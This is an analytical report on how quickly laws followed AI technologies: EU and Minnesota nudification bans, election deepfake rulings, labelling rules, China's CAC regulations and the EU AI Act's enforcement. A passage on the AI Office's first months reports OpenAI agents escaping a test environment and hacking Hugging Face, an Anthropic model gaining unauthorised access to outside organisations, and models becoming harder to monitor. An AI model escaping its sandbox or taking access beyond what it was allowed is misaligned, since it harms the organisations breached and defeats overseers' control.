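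The test cannot prove that the sites broke the law, because the woman in the picture did not exist. But a site that accepts a realistic photo with only a box saying the person has consented as a check would probably accept a photo of a real person too. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators test sites with real images that people have donated for the purpose, which seems a sensible way to find out.

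The only site that had apparently gone offline was subject to Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is consistent with the case of Clearview, the New York company that ignored European fines, although a single site is not much evidence. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament and a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The first day is too early to judge enforcement fairly, but authorities had known the date since July.

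The best way to reach foreign sites may be through the companies they depend on. Mantzarlis found that nudifiers still used services from Google and Cloudflare, and that Meta was running ads for the platform behind one of them. The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of these tools. All three have much more to lose in Europe than an anonymous website does.

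### Models and images already in circulation

At least two of the sites appeared to use Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. If a regulator shuts down a site, its owner can launch a new one with the same model within days. Other people run such models on their own computers, where no provider can see what they make.

The EU rules partly address this problem. According to Koever, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, counts as the developer of a new system and is liable for it. The original developer is therefore not responsible for every misuse. AlgorithmWatch had warned that such broad responsibility could stifle research and strengthen the biggest companies. But the AI Act generally puts no duties on people using AI for personal purposes, so someone who used it at home to make a nude image from a colleague's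 photo would be subject only to national criminal law.

Hosting sites are a more practical target. AI Forensics, a research group, audited small applications that users had published on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Only 3% of them moderated their own output, The Next Web reports, although Hugging Face's rules ban sexual images made without consent. Better moderation on these sites would at least make the tools harder to find.

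Waiting probably made this gap worse. In 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, one of the first powerful image generators that people could download. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data for a later version that year, but users kept copies of the earlier one. Under an earlier rule, the company might have filtered the first release too. Another developer might still have released an unfiltered model, or users might have retrained a filtered one, so the rule could have reduced the problem but not prevented it.

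The ban also does not address existing pictures. Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's women members.

That headline figure is broad. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of them online at the time, about 3% of the women. Another measure counted 22 members whose names and biographies or portraits appeared on pages linking to a nudifier, whether or not anyone had used it. Some results were old search entries for images that might have been removed or never existed. But searching by name would miss unlabelled pictures and private chats, where a deepfake of someone who is not famous is most likely to circulate. The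 study is therefore less reliable as a count of victims than as evidence that deepfakes target women in politics far more than men.

Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines drop every page of a website once authorities have seized it. Their results support this, since searches for 26 members still returned entries from seized or otherwise removed sites.

### The objection to Minnesota's ban

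Minnesota banned nudification before the EU did. Its law took effect on 1 August 2026, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). It prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users generate realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

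xAI sued days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban could catch harmless pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear, and that a company whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion, as TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* describes. Mike Masnick of the news site Techdirt, who has no sympathy for Musk or for nudifiers, agreed that the law was far too broad. Masnick (2026) wrote that in the rush to attack bad apps, Minnesota had produced a law that was "pretty clearly unconstitutional" and had let Musk pose as a defender of free speech.

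On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. He called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). He refused mainly because xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, and its delay in suing weighed against it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). On 2 October, a federal appeals court paused the law in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. Neither decision is therefore much guide to whether a state may ban these tools.

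The criticism of the bill's drafting is stronger than the criticism that it was rushed. Legislators had been considering the bill since early 2025, and only one of the 198 who voted opposed it, so more time might not have produced a narrower law. The EU's version addresses some of the objections by making an exception for consent and allowing for reasonable safeguards, but it leaves companies less certain about what they must do.

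Minnesota's law had an effect while it lasted. According to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, Grok had already changed in the state before Frank's September ruling. A specific law can evidently change a large company's product within weeks, even while the company fights it in court.

### Election deepfakes

Some states passed laws on political deepfakes before there was much of a problem. In September 2019, Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to influence the result, and California passed a civil law the same year. By June 2026, more than 30 states had laws on political deepfakes, according to *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026). Most of these laws require a label, while some ban deceptive deepfakes or let candidates sue over them.

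California's later law led to the most important ruling. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative YouTuber, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of her voice called her unqualified. Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Gavin Newsom promised to make such videos illegal. A law banning materially deceptive election content took effect in September, seven weeks before the presidential election. Kohls sued the same day, and Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law two weeks later.

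Mendez struck the law down in August 2025. Because it restricted speech based on its content, California had to show that the law served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The judge accepted that protecting elections was important, but the law covered any deceptive content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, which includes much ordinary political mockery. He thought people could answer false videos with more speech, and candidates could still sue for defamation.

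Mills attributes the rulings in California and Hawaii to a lack of satire exemptions, but California's law did exempt satire if it carried a label in letters as large as the biggest text in the video. On Kohls's video, the label would have filled the screen. Mendez also struck down a companion law that required platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, this time because it conflicted with Section 230. In September 2026 another federal court found that Montana's law infringed political speech, though the ruling was narrow.

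Kohls did less well in Minnesota, where he and a state legislator challenged a 2023 law against election deepfakes. In its *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to suspend the law. The law covers only deepfakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, so it did not apply to Kohls's labelled parodies and he had no standing to sue. The legislator had waited too long to seek an injunction. The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional, but a law limited to convincing fakes threatens less satire than California's did.

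Regulators have also used general law to punish someone for an election deepfake in at least one case. In January 2024 a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under rules against falsifying caller ID, so it did not need to decide whether the fake voice was protected speech.

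### Labels

If a law requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce, no one has to judge whether a picture is satire to apply it. Software can attach a record of a picture's origin to the file, or hide a watermark in the pixels for a detector to find. A screenshot usually lacks the record. Watermarks are more likely to survive, but determined users can often damage them.

California's AI Transparency Act and the EU's labelling rules both began to apply at the start of August 2026, about eight and a half years after the first deepfakes and four years after image generators reached millions of people in 2022. China had required labels since January 2023.

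*California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a California law that requires the makers of widely used AI systems to embed data in the content those systems generate. The data must be difficult to remove and must show that AI made the content, which system made it and when. Large platforms do not have to let users see the data until January 2027, so until then a social network can show a picture that carries the data without giving users a way to see it. From 2028, new phones and cameras must be able to record the origin of real pictures. Josh Becker, the state senator behind the law, said that legislators had waited so that the technical standards would be practical.

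According to the EU's AI Act and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), companies that provide AI systems must add machine-readable marks to the output, and those who publish deepfakes professionally must label them visibly. The visible label on an obviously satirical or artistic work must not spoil people's enjoyment of it, which avoids the problem that defeated California's election law. Failing to mark content can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

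Systems on the EU market before August had until 2 December to add the marks. The Commission had proposed giving them until February 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The shorter period still exempted almost every popular image generator for the first four months. It is too early to know how many now comply.

Early signs from the United States are mixed at best. Detection tools were missing when California's AI labeling law took effect (Gonzalez, 2026, *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*). Mills describes a September report that found AI-generated advertisements were widely used in the midterm elections but inconsistently disclosed, even though many states require disclosure.

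Labels should help honest publishers and make some fakes easier to trace. But people who want to deceive can use a downloaded model that adds no marks, and viewers may then trust an unmarked fake more than they would have before. A label is also little help to a teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her, because the classmates usually know it is fake.

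## China's rules for feeds, faces, deepfakes and chatbots

Since 2021, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has issued a series of narrow regulations. They include China's labelling duty, which is more than three years older than Europe's and California's. The CAC belongs to both the government and the Communist Party, and its central job has always been to control online content. In *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls China the first country to implement detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI. People in China had already lived with several of these technologies for years when the rules came in.

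| Technology | Draft rule | Rule applies from | Mass deployment | Rule delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 2016 | 5 to 6 years |
| Deepfakes | January 2022 | January 2023 | August 2019 | 3.5 years |
| Public chatbots | April 2023 | August 2023 | Late August 2023 | None |
| Face recognition | August 2023 | June 2025 | Between 2017 and early 2020 | 5 to 8 years |
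| Companion chatbots | December 2025 | July 2026 | 2023 | About 3 years |

The dates for mass deployment are approximate. Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched in 2012 and had become China's most popular news app by 2016. Zao, a face-swapping app, topped Apple's Chinese app store within days of its release in August 2019. The date for companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner, is the least certain. It is based on the app Glow, which app stores removed in 2023 after complaints about sexual content, according to Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup*.

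### Toutiao and the party's editors

The party's main objection to recommender algorithms was political. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a magazine that Toutiao did not try to teach its readers any values and did not need an editor-in-chief. The People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, replied that the age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. Sheehan explains that the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao had handed that decision to software.

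The authorities punished ByteDance long before they had a regulation on algorithms. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app. The authorities therefore still exercised control during the five to six years in the table, even though they had no specific rule.

The March 2022 regulation, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), requires platforms to spread "positive energy" and to promote approved content on front pages and lists of trending topics. It also gives users the right to switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags a platform uses to describe their interests. Companies may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction or use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably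 different prices.

Waiting improved one part of the regulation. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu reported that food delivery apps' algorithms set deadlines so tight that riders ran red lights, sometimes with fatal results. Advisers on the regulation told Sheehan that public anger after the article led to a duty to protect workers' pay and rest. A rule written in 2017, when the party was mainly worried about news, would probably have left delivery riders out.

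### Face recognition by companies and by the state

Chinese authorities began using AI surveillance widely between 2017 and early 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and Chinese companies went on to dominate the world market for facial recognition. The government had little reason to restrict an industry it was both promoting and buying from. Chesterman notes that many people credited China's relaxed approach to personal data with giving its AI companies a tremendous advantage.

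A general data protection law has covered face data since November 2021, but the first regulation specifically on face recognition took effect only in June 2025. Organisations must have a specific purpose and a real need for the technology. They may not make a face scan the only way to verify identity if another method would work, and they must register with the authorities once they store face data on 100,000 people.

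These duties matter mostly to companies. Facial recognition cameras are allowed in public places where public security requires them, and the police could claim that for nearly all their cameras. Sheehan writes that China's data and AI rules meaningfully protect citizens from companies but do not give them the same protection from the party-state. Someone suing the police over facial recognition, as Edward Bridges did in South Wales, could expect little help from the 2025 regulation, so the rule delay for police use has arguably not ended.

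### Deepfakes and the arrival of ChatGPT

Regulators moved faster on deepfakes. In February 2019 a video that swapped one actress's face for another's in an old television drama spread across the Chinese internet. Two months later a legislative committee proposed banning such fabrications in the new Civil Code, which took effect in January 2021. After the app Zao appeared, the CAC issued rules on online audio and video that banned AI-made "fake news" and required labels. These rules took effect in January 2020, about four months after the app's release. Sheehan considers them slapdash and vague in scope, so the fuller regulation of January 2023 is a better measure of the delay.

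That regulation covers "deep synthesis", a term for AI-generated media. The technology company Tencent promoted the term in 2020 as a neutral alternative to "deepfake", hoping to discourage harsh rules, but its breadth may have encouraged regulators to cover AI-generated text and images of every kind. Providers must watermark what their systems produce, add a visible label to anything that could mislead the public, and remind users to get people's consent before editing their faces or voices.

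Officials signed the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A copy of the provisions shows that the regulator's website did not carry the final text until 11 December. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, calls this a striking example of how quickly AI rules become obsolete.

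The CAC did find the regulation insufficient. Sheehan (2023) explains in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that labels suit fake videos better than text from a chatbot, and that the rules covered only services provided over the internet. But the regulation is still in force, and chatbot companies must follow it alongside the newer rules, so "obsolete" is too strong. In September 2025 the authorities added to it by requiring a hidden label in the file's data as well as visible ones. An incomplete early rule can evidently still be useful if the regulator can add to it within months.

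### How the chatbot rules were softened

In April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI that was close to impossible to obey. It would have required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which nobody can do for text from millions of websites. Baidu, which had opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month earlier, lobbied quietly for changes, and scholars published specific suggestions. *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (Sun and Zeng) and *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) compare the draft with the final rules, and the changes below are taken from them.

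| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure that it is true and accurate | Take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Systems not offered to the public | Unclear | Exempt |
| Security assessment and filing | All public services, before launch | Services that could sway public opinion, with no explicit deadline before launch |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
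| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Suspension, with no fines in the regulation itself |

Regulators made some of these changes because people who build models told them what was technically possible. They revised the text after a month of consultation, before most of the public had used a Chinese chatbot. But companies could easily have obeyed the ban on profiling, so dropping it looks more like a concession. The final version also left out a requirement for real names, but the deep synthesis rules still contained one, so Jia and Wang were wrong to think that users could now stay anonymous.

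The economy mattered too. Growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind. The Carnegie Endowment argues that China's leaders loosen control of technology when they feel weak and tighten it when they feel strong. If so, the same objections might have achieved much less in 2021, when the government was fining China's largest technology companies and felt confident about AI.

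### Registration before release

Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the regulation took effect. By 4 September, eleven companies had reportedly received approval to offer generative AI to the public, according to Sun and Zeng. They needed approval because of the algorithm registry, a filing system that began with the rules on feeds.

Under the registry's rules, a company whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people has ten working days after launch to report what the algorithm does and submit its own security assessment. If the papers are complete, the regulator issues a number within 30 working days, and the company displays it in the app. The public sees a short description, but the regulator also receives details it keeps private, such as which datasets the company used for training and whether they include biometric data.

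For generative AI, the regulator made this close to a licence by withholding the number until it was satisfied with the model. At first, companies and officials decided in informal discussions what was safe enough. In October 2023 a standards body drafted tests. Under the draft, less than 4% of the content in each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90% of answers to prompts on sensitive subjects such as politics and ideology had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how often a model could refuse to answer, so a company couldn't pass by having its chatbot refuse every political question.

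Companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The industry therefore grew despite the checks before release, although these totals leave out services that companies delayed or abandoned. The checks also hurt Chinese companies less than they would have hurt companies in an open market. OpenAI did not accept registrations from China, and the regulation lets authorities block foreign services that break Chinese rules. Some people bought ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao, but Baidu did not face a foreign rival that could openly sign up users across China while Baidu waited for its filing number.

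### Why an agency can be quicker than a parliament

One bureau of the CAC usually writes the first draft with outside lawyers and engineers. Other bureaus and ministries comment, then the public can comment, and the ministries review the draft again before the agencies involved sign it. No legislature has to vote. The generative AI rules took effect four months after the public draft, the feed rules after six months and the deep synthesis rules after almost a year. By contrast, China's cabinet announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a general AI law for the national legislature, and the government then delayed it. Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act, but it was taking so long that they had to go ahead without it.

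An agency can also issue a rough rule and correct it later, as the CAC did with deepfakes. This is close to what Collingridge recommended, although Sheehan notes that it can confuse the companies that have to comply.

However, the drafting times make China look faster than it was, because an agency can write a rule quickly once its leaders want one, and drafting times leave out the years before that. More than five years passed between the People's Daily's first attack on Toutiao and the feed regulation, and the party's Central Committee didn't list recommender algorithms and deepfakes as subjects for regulation until December 2020. The face recognition rules took nearly two years from draft to application, even though they didn't have to go through a parliament.

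### Compliance and the companion shutdowns

Platforms did add switches that let users turn off recommendations. A manager at one delivery company told Sheehan in 2022 that changing its algorithm had become a top engineering priority, and the delivery platform Meituan says it now calculates four delivery times and gives riders the longest. It is less clear whether riders are better off, since anecdotal evidence suggests the work is still gruelling. The Carnegie Endowment judges many other provisions, including the one on positive energy, too vague to enforce. Regulators have been more thorough with chatbots, sending specialised teams to check how they answer politically sensitive questions.

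The enforcement delay is hard to measure because regulators often pressure companies in meetings. The fines are too small to explain why companies comply. The maximum under the feed rules is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), a trivial amount for ByteDance. Losing access to app stores is a far more serious threat.

The companion rules show how quickly large companies can respond. Earlier regulations had focused on what chatbots say and largely ignored emotional dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the new duties. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, or encourage users of any age to become dependent. They must show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and step in if a user seems suicidal. The regulation itself requires them to submit a safety assessment before launch, and another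 when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that they have done so.

Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, had warned that the draft could significantly burden companies. On 15 July, the day the rules took effect, China's two biggest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, with about 345 million and 166 million monthly users, shut down their user-created characters, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. This spared their companies much of the burden. Users, some of whom had modelled their characters on dead relatives, had ten days' notice.

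The rules did not ban such characters for adults. They left companies to judge what counts as sustained emotional interaction, and the big platforms were cautious. Smaller apps kept running. Doubao sent its users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app. Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that it "may" check ages, and children can get round a check by registering with an adult's identity number. The rules changed the most visible products within days but may have moved some users to apps with weaker protection.

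### What other countries could copy

A democracy could adopt many of China's regulatory methods. It could write narrow rules and revise them often, use one registry for several technologies, and require a new safety assessment when a product reaches a certain number of users. It could also consult on a specific draft, as China did in 2023, so that engineers can identify duties that are impossible to meet. Just Security would like American regulators to treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right, but doubts that copying China's whole approach would make sense.

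Much of China's speed depends on its political system. American companies have challenged state feed laws in court within months or even days, and the First Amendment would bar the government from testing whether a chatbot's political answers are acceptable. An American agency would need authority from Congress to hold back a product, and the company could challenge the refusal in court. Such a system would be slower, but companies would know what they had to prove and officials would have to justify their decisions.

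A registry can also include the government's own algorithms. While the CAC was consulting on its feed rules, one expert pointed to a New York City directory of algorithms used by city agencies. China's public registry contains similar descriptions, but of algorithms that companies use.

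## ChatGPT and the EU AI Act

While China issued a series of narrow regulations, the EU set out to write one law for all kinds of AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, were still working on the text. The proposal had no rules for the kind of model behind ChatGPT, so negotiators had to add them late.

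### How the proposal missed general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and class others as high-risk, including software for screening job applicants, grading exams or deciding who gets credit. Companies selling high-risk systems would have to manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make sure a person could oversee the system. Companies offering chatbots would only have to make sure people were told they were talking to a machine, and most other software would face no new requirements.

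The proposal's approach suits a system built for one job. A company that sells software for ranking job applications knows what its customers will do with it and can test it on past applications. But a general-purpose model can rank applicants, write children's stories and debug code. Wang and Barocas point out in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) that such uses carry very different risks and that evaluators have no single task to test the model against. The proposal would have left the duties to whichever company turned the model into a hiring tool, even if that company knew nothing about how the developer had trained the model.

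Governments had noticed the omission before ChatGPT. A Council draft mentioned general-purpose AI in November 2021, and the position they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, would have extended some of the high-risk duties to such AI. Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) is therefore only partly right to treat the omission as a demonstration of the pacing problem.

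ChatGPT made it urgent to decide how the Act should cover general-purpose AI models, and it led lawmakers to change their approach. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate duties for the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy objected that November. They preferred codes of conduct, partly because they feared the duties would harm European developers such as Mistral. In December the negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

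### What model developers have to do

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of free, open-source models do not have to provide the documentation, unless the model is in the more powerful group.

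The Act calls that group models with systemic risk. Their developers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among those risks. Developers must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

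The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common estimate for training a language model is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With twice as much text, it would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and fall under the heavier duties.

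Computing power is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before training starts. But Wang and Barocas argue that such technical measures are often poor proxies for harm. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, soon illustrated the problem. It performed about as well as leading American models, but it used only 37 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

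The Act allows for such mistakes. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it, for example because many businesses rely on it. The Commission can also change the threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The threshold is therefore easier to correct than one that only a new law could change, as Collingridge would have advised. Correction still depends on officials noticing that a small model has become dangerous.

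### From ChatGPT's release to the first duties

ChatGPT's release is the best date for the start of mass deployment, because the service reached 100 million users in about two months. The Act's duties for new models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 32 months after the release. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, at 44 months. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, at 56 months.

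The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) rewrote parts of the two articles that contain the timetable but did not change the deadlines for general-purpose models.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, such as the one on scraping faces | February 2025 | Unchanged, but a ban on nudification tools follows in December 2026 |
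| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labels and other transparency duties | August 2026 | Unchanged, but older systems have until December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Duties for models on the market before August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
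| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The rule delay is 32 months, since developers were legally bound from August 2025. It took 44 months before anyone could make them comply, because the Commission could only ask until its enforcement powers began in August 2026. When Anthropic came under pressure that year to give EU institutions access to its model Claude Mythos, a Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure access "if needed" once those powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

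Developers used the year to prepare. They received the final code of practice only on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began, so an immediate threat of fines would have been harsh. The extra two years for older models are harder to defend, because ChatGPT's original users were using those models, many of which will have gone out of service by August 2027 without ever having to comply.

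### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office, which enforces the model rules within the European Commission, can demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk and take a model off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission prefers to discuss compliance privately first and use these powers if that is not enough.

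Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

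By then the office had a more serious matter to deal with. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and made formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

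Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument should be stronger for a model that customers could already use than for one that had not been released. If the companies win, the Act will have a large gap, because a model that can break out of a test can do damage before it goes on sale. An earlier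 start date would not have closed this gap, which comes from how the Act defines its scope.

The office also has few staff for the job, with 36 in its evaluation unit when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An open letter described by Uuk points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to improve its ability to check claims about computing power and test results. The Omnibus directs the Commission to give the office enough staff and money but doesn't specify how much.

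A Commission spokesman nonetheless told reporters on 11 September that the AI Act "is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does have that power, but "fully enforced" was an exaggeration, since the high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 and the office had not yet fined anyone. As of early December 2026, there were still no reports of a fine or a binding order against a model developer. The enforcement delay has therefore reached 16 months, the first 12 of which were imposed by the Act itself.

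### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, exactly four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. It acted under the GDPR, a general data protection law that already had a regulator in every EU country. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also cited inaccurate answers about real people and a data breach ten days earlier that had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

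OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante set out the changes OpenAI had to make, and the service returned on the 28th. By then OpenAI had published more information about its use of data, added an age check for Italian users and given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training.

A regulator used the GDPR, a five-year-old law, to force changes to ChatGPT in less than a month, more than two years before the AI Act's duties for AI models began. The changes came quickly because the GDPR allows urgent temporary orders and because OpenAI had a large public service that the regulator could interrupt. Clearview, which ignored its European fines, had no comparable service.

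In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, mainly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform people. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, the Garante's only lasting results were the changes OpenAI had made in the first weeks of the case.

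The response under general law was also uneven. Other European regulators set up a joint task force but left ChatGPT online, so Italians went a month without a service that people in neighbouring countries could still use. Data protection law also could not have fully replaced the AI Act, because it protects people whose data a company handles but does not require a developer to find out whether its model can help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid.

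### Postponing the high-risk duties

The duties for high-risk uses were the core of the 2021 proposal, and companies were due to start complying with most of them on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July, and postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and credit by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year.

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed a delay in September 2025, stressing that technical standards must be ready and national authorities in place (MLex, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). Neither condition looked likely to be met in time, and the Commission proposed the delay two months later. Under its proposal, the duties would have started once the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the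 latest possible dates. The Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed, which gives companies more certainty and standards bodies less reason to hope for another extension. The Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The case for delay is mostly practical. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, secure and based on good data, but it leaves most of the detail to standards. Without them, a small company selling exam software would have to guess how much testing is enough and could be fined for guessing wrong. Many countries were also not ready to supervise companies. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their central contact points by March 2026,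 although the deadline was August 2025. According to the Omnibus, such delays had made the burden on companies "heavier than expected".

Opponents replied that governments were using their own lateness as a reason to protect people less. Companies already use AI to reject job applicants, and 16 more months without the Act's safeguards could affect many people. Rewarding companies that lobbied for a pause over those that spent money preparing also makes the next deadline less believable. General law still covers some of the harm, since a rejected applicant can sue for discrimination, but the applicant may never learn that software made the decision or be able to show that it was biased.

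The delay seems defensible where standards are missing, but it will let some systems avoid the duties for much longer than 16 months. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Under the original timetable, a hiring tool first sold in October 2027 would have had to comply immediately. Now it can stay exempt as long as its design does not change significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030. The EU could have postponed the duties but kept August 2026 as the cut-off for this exemption. Moving both dates gave companies a reason to launch products before the duties start and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

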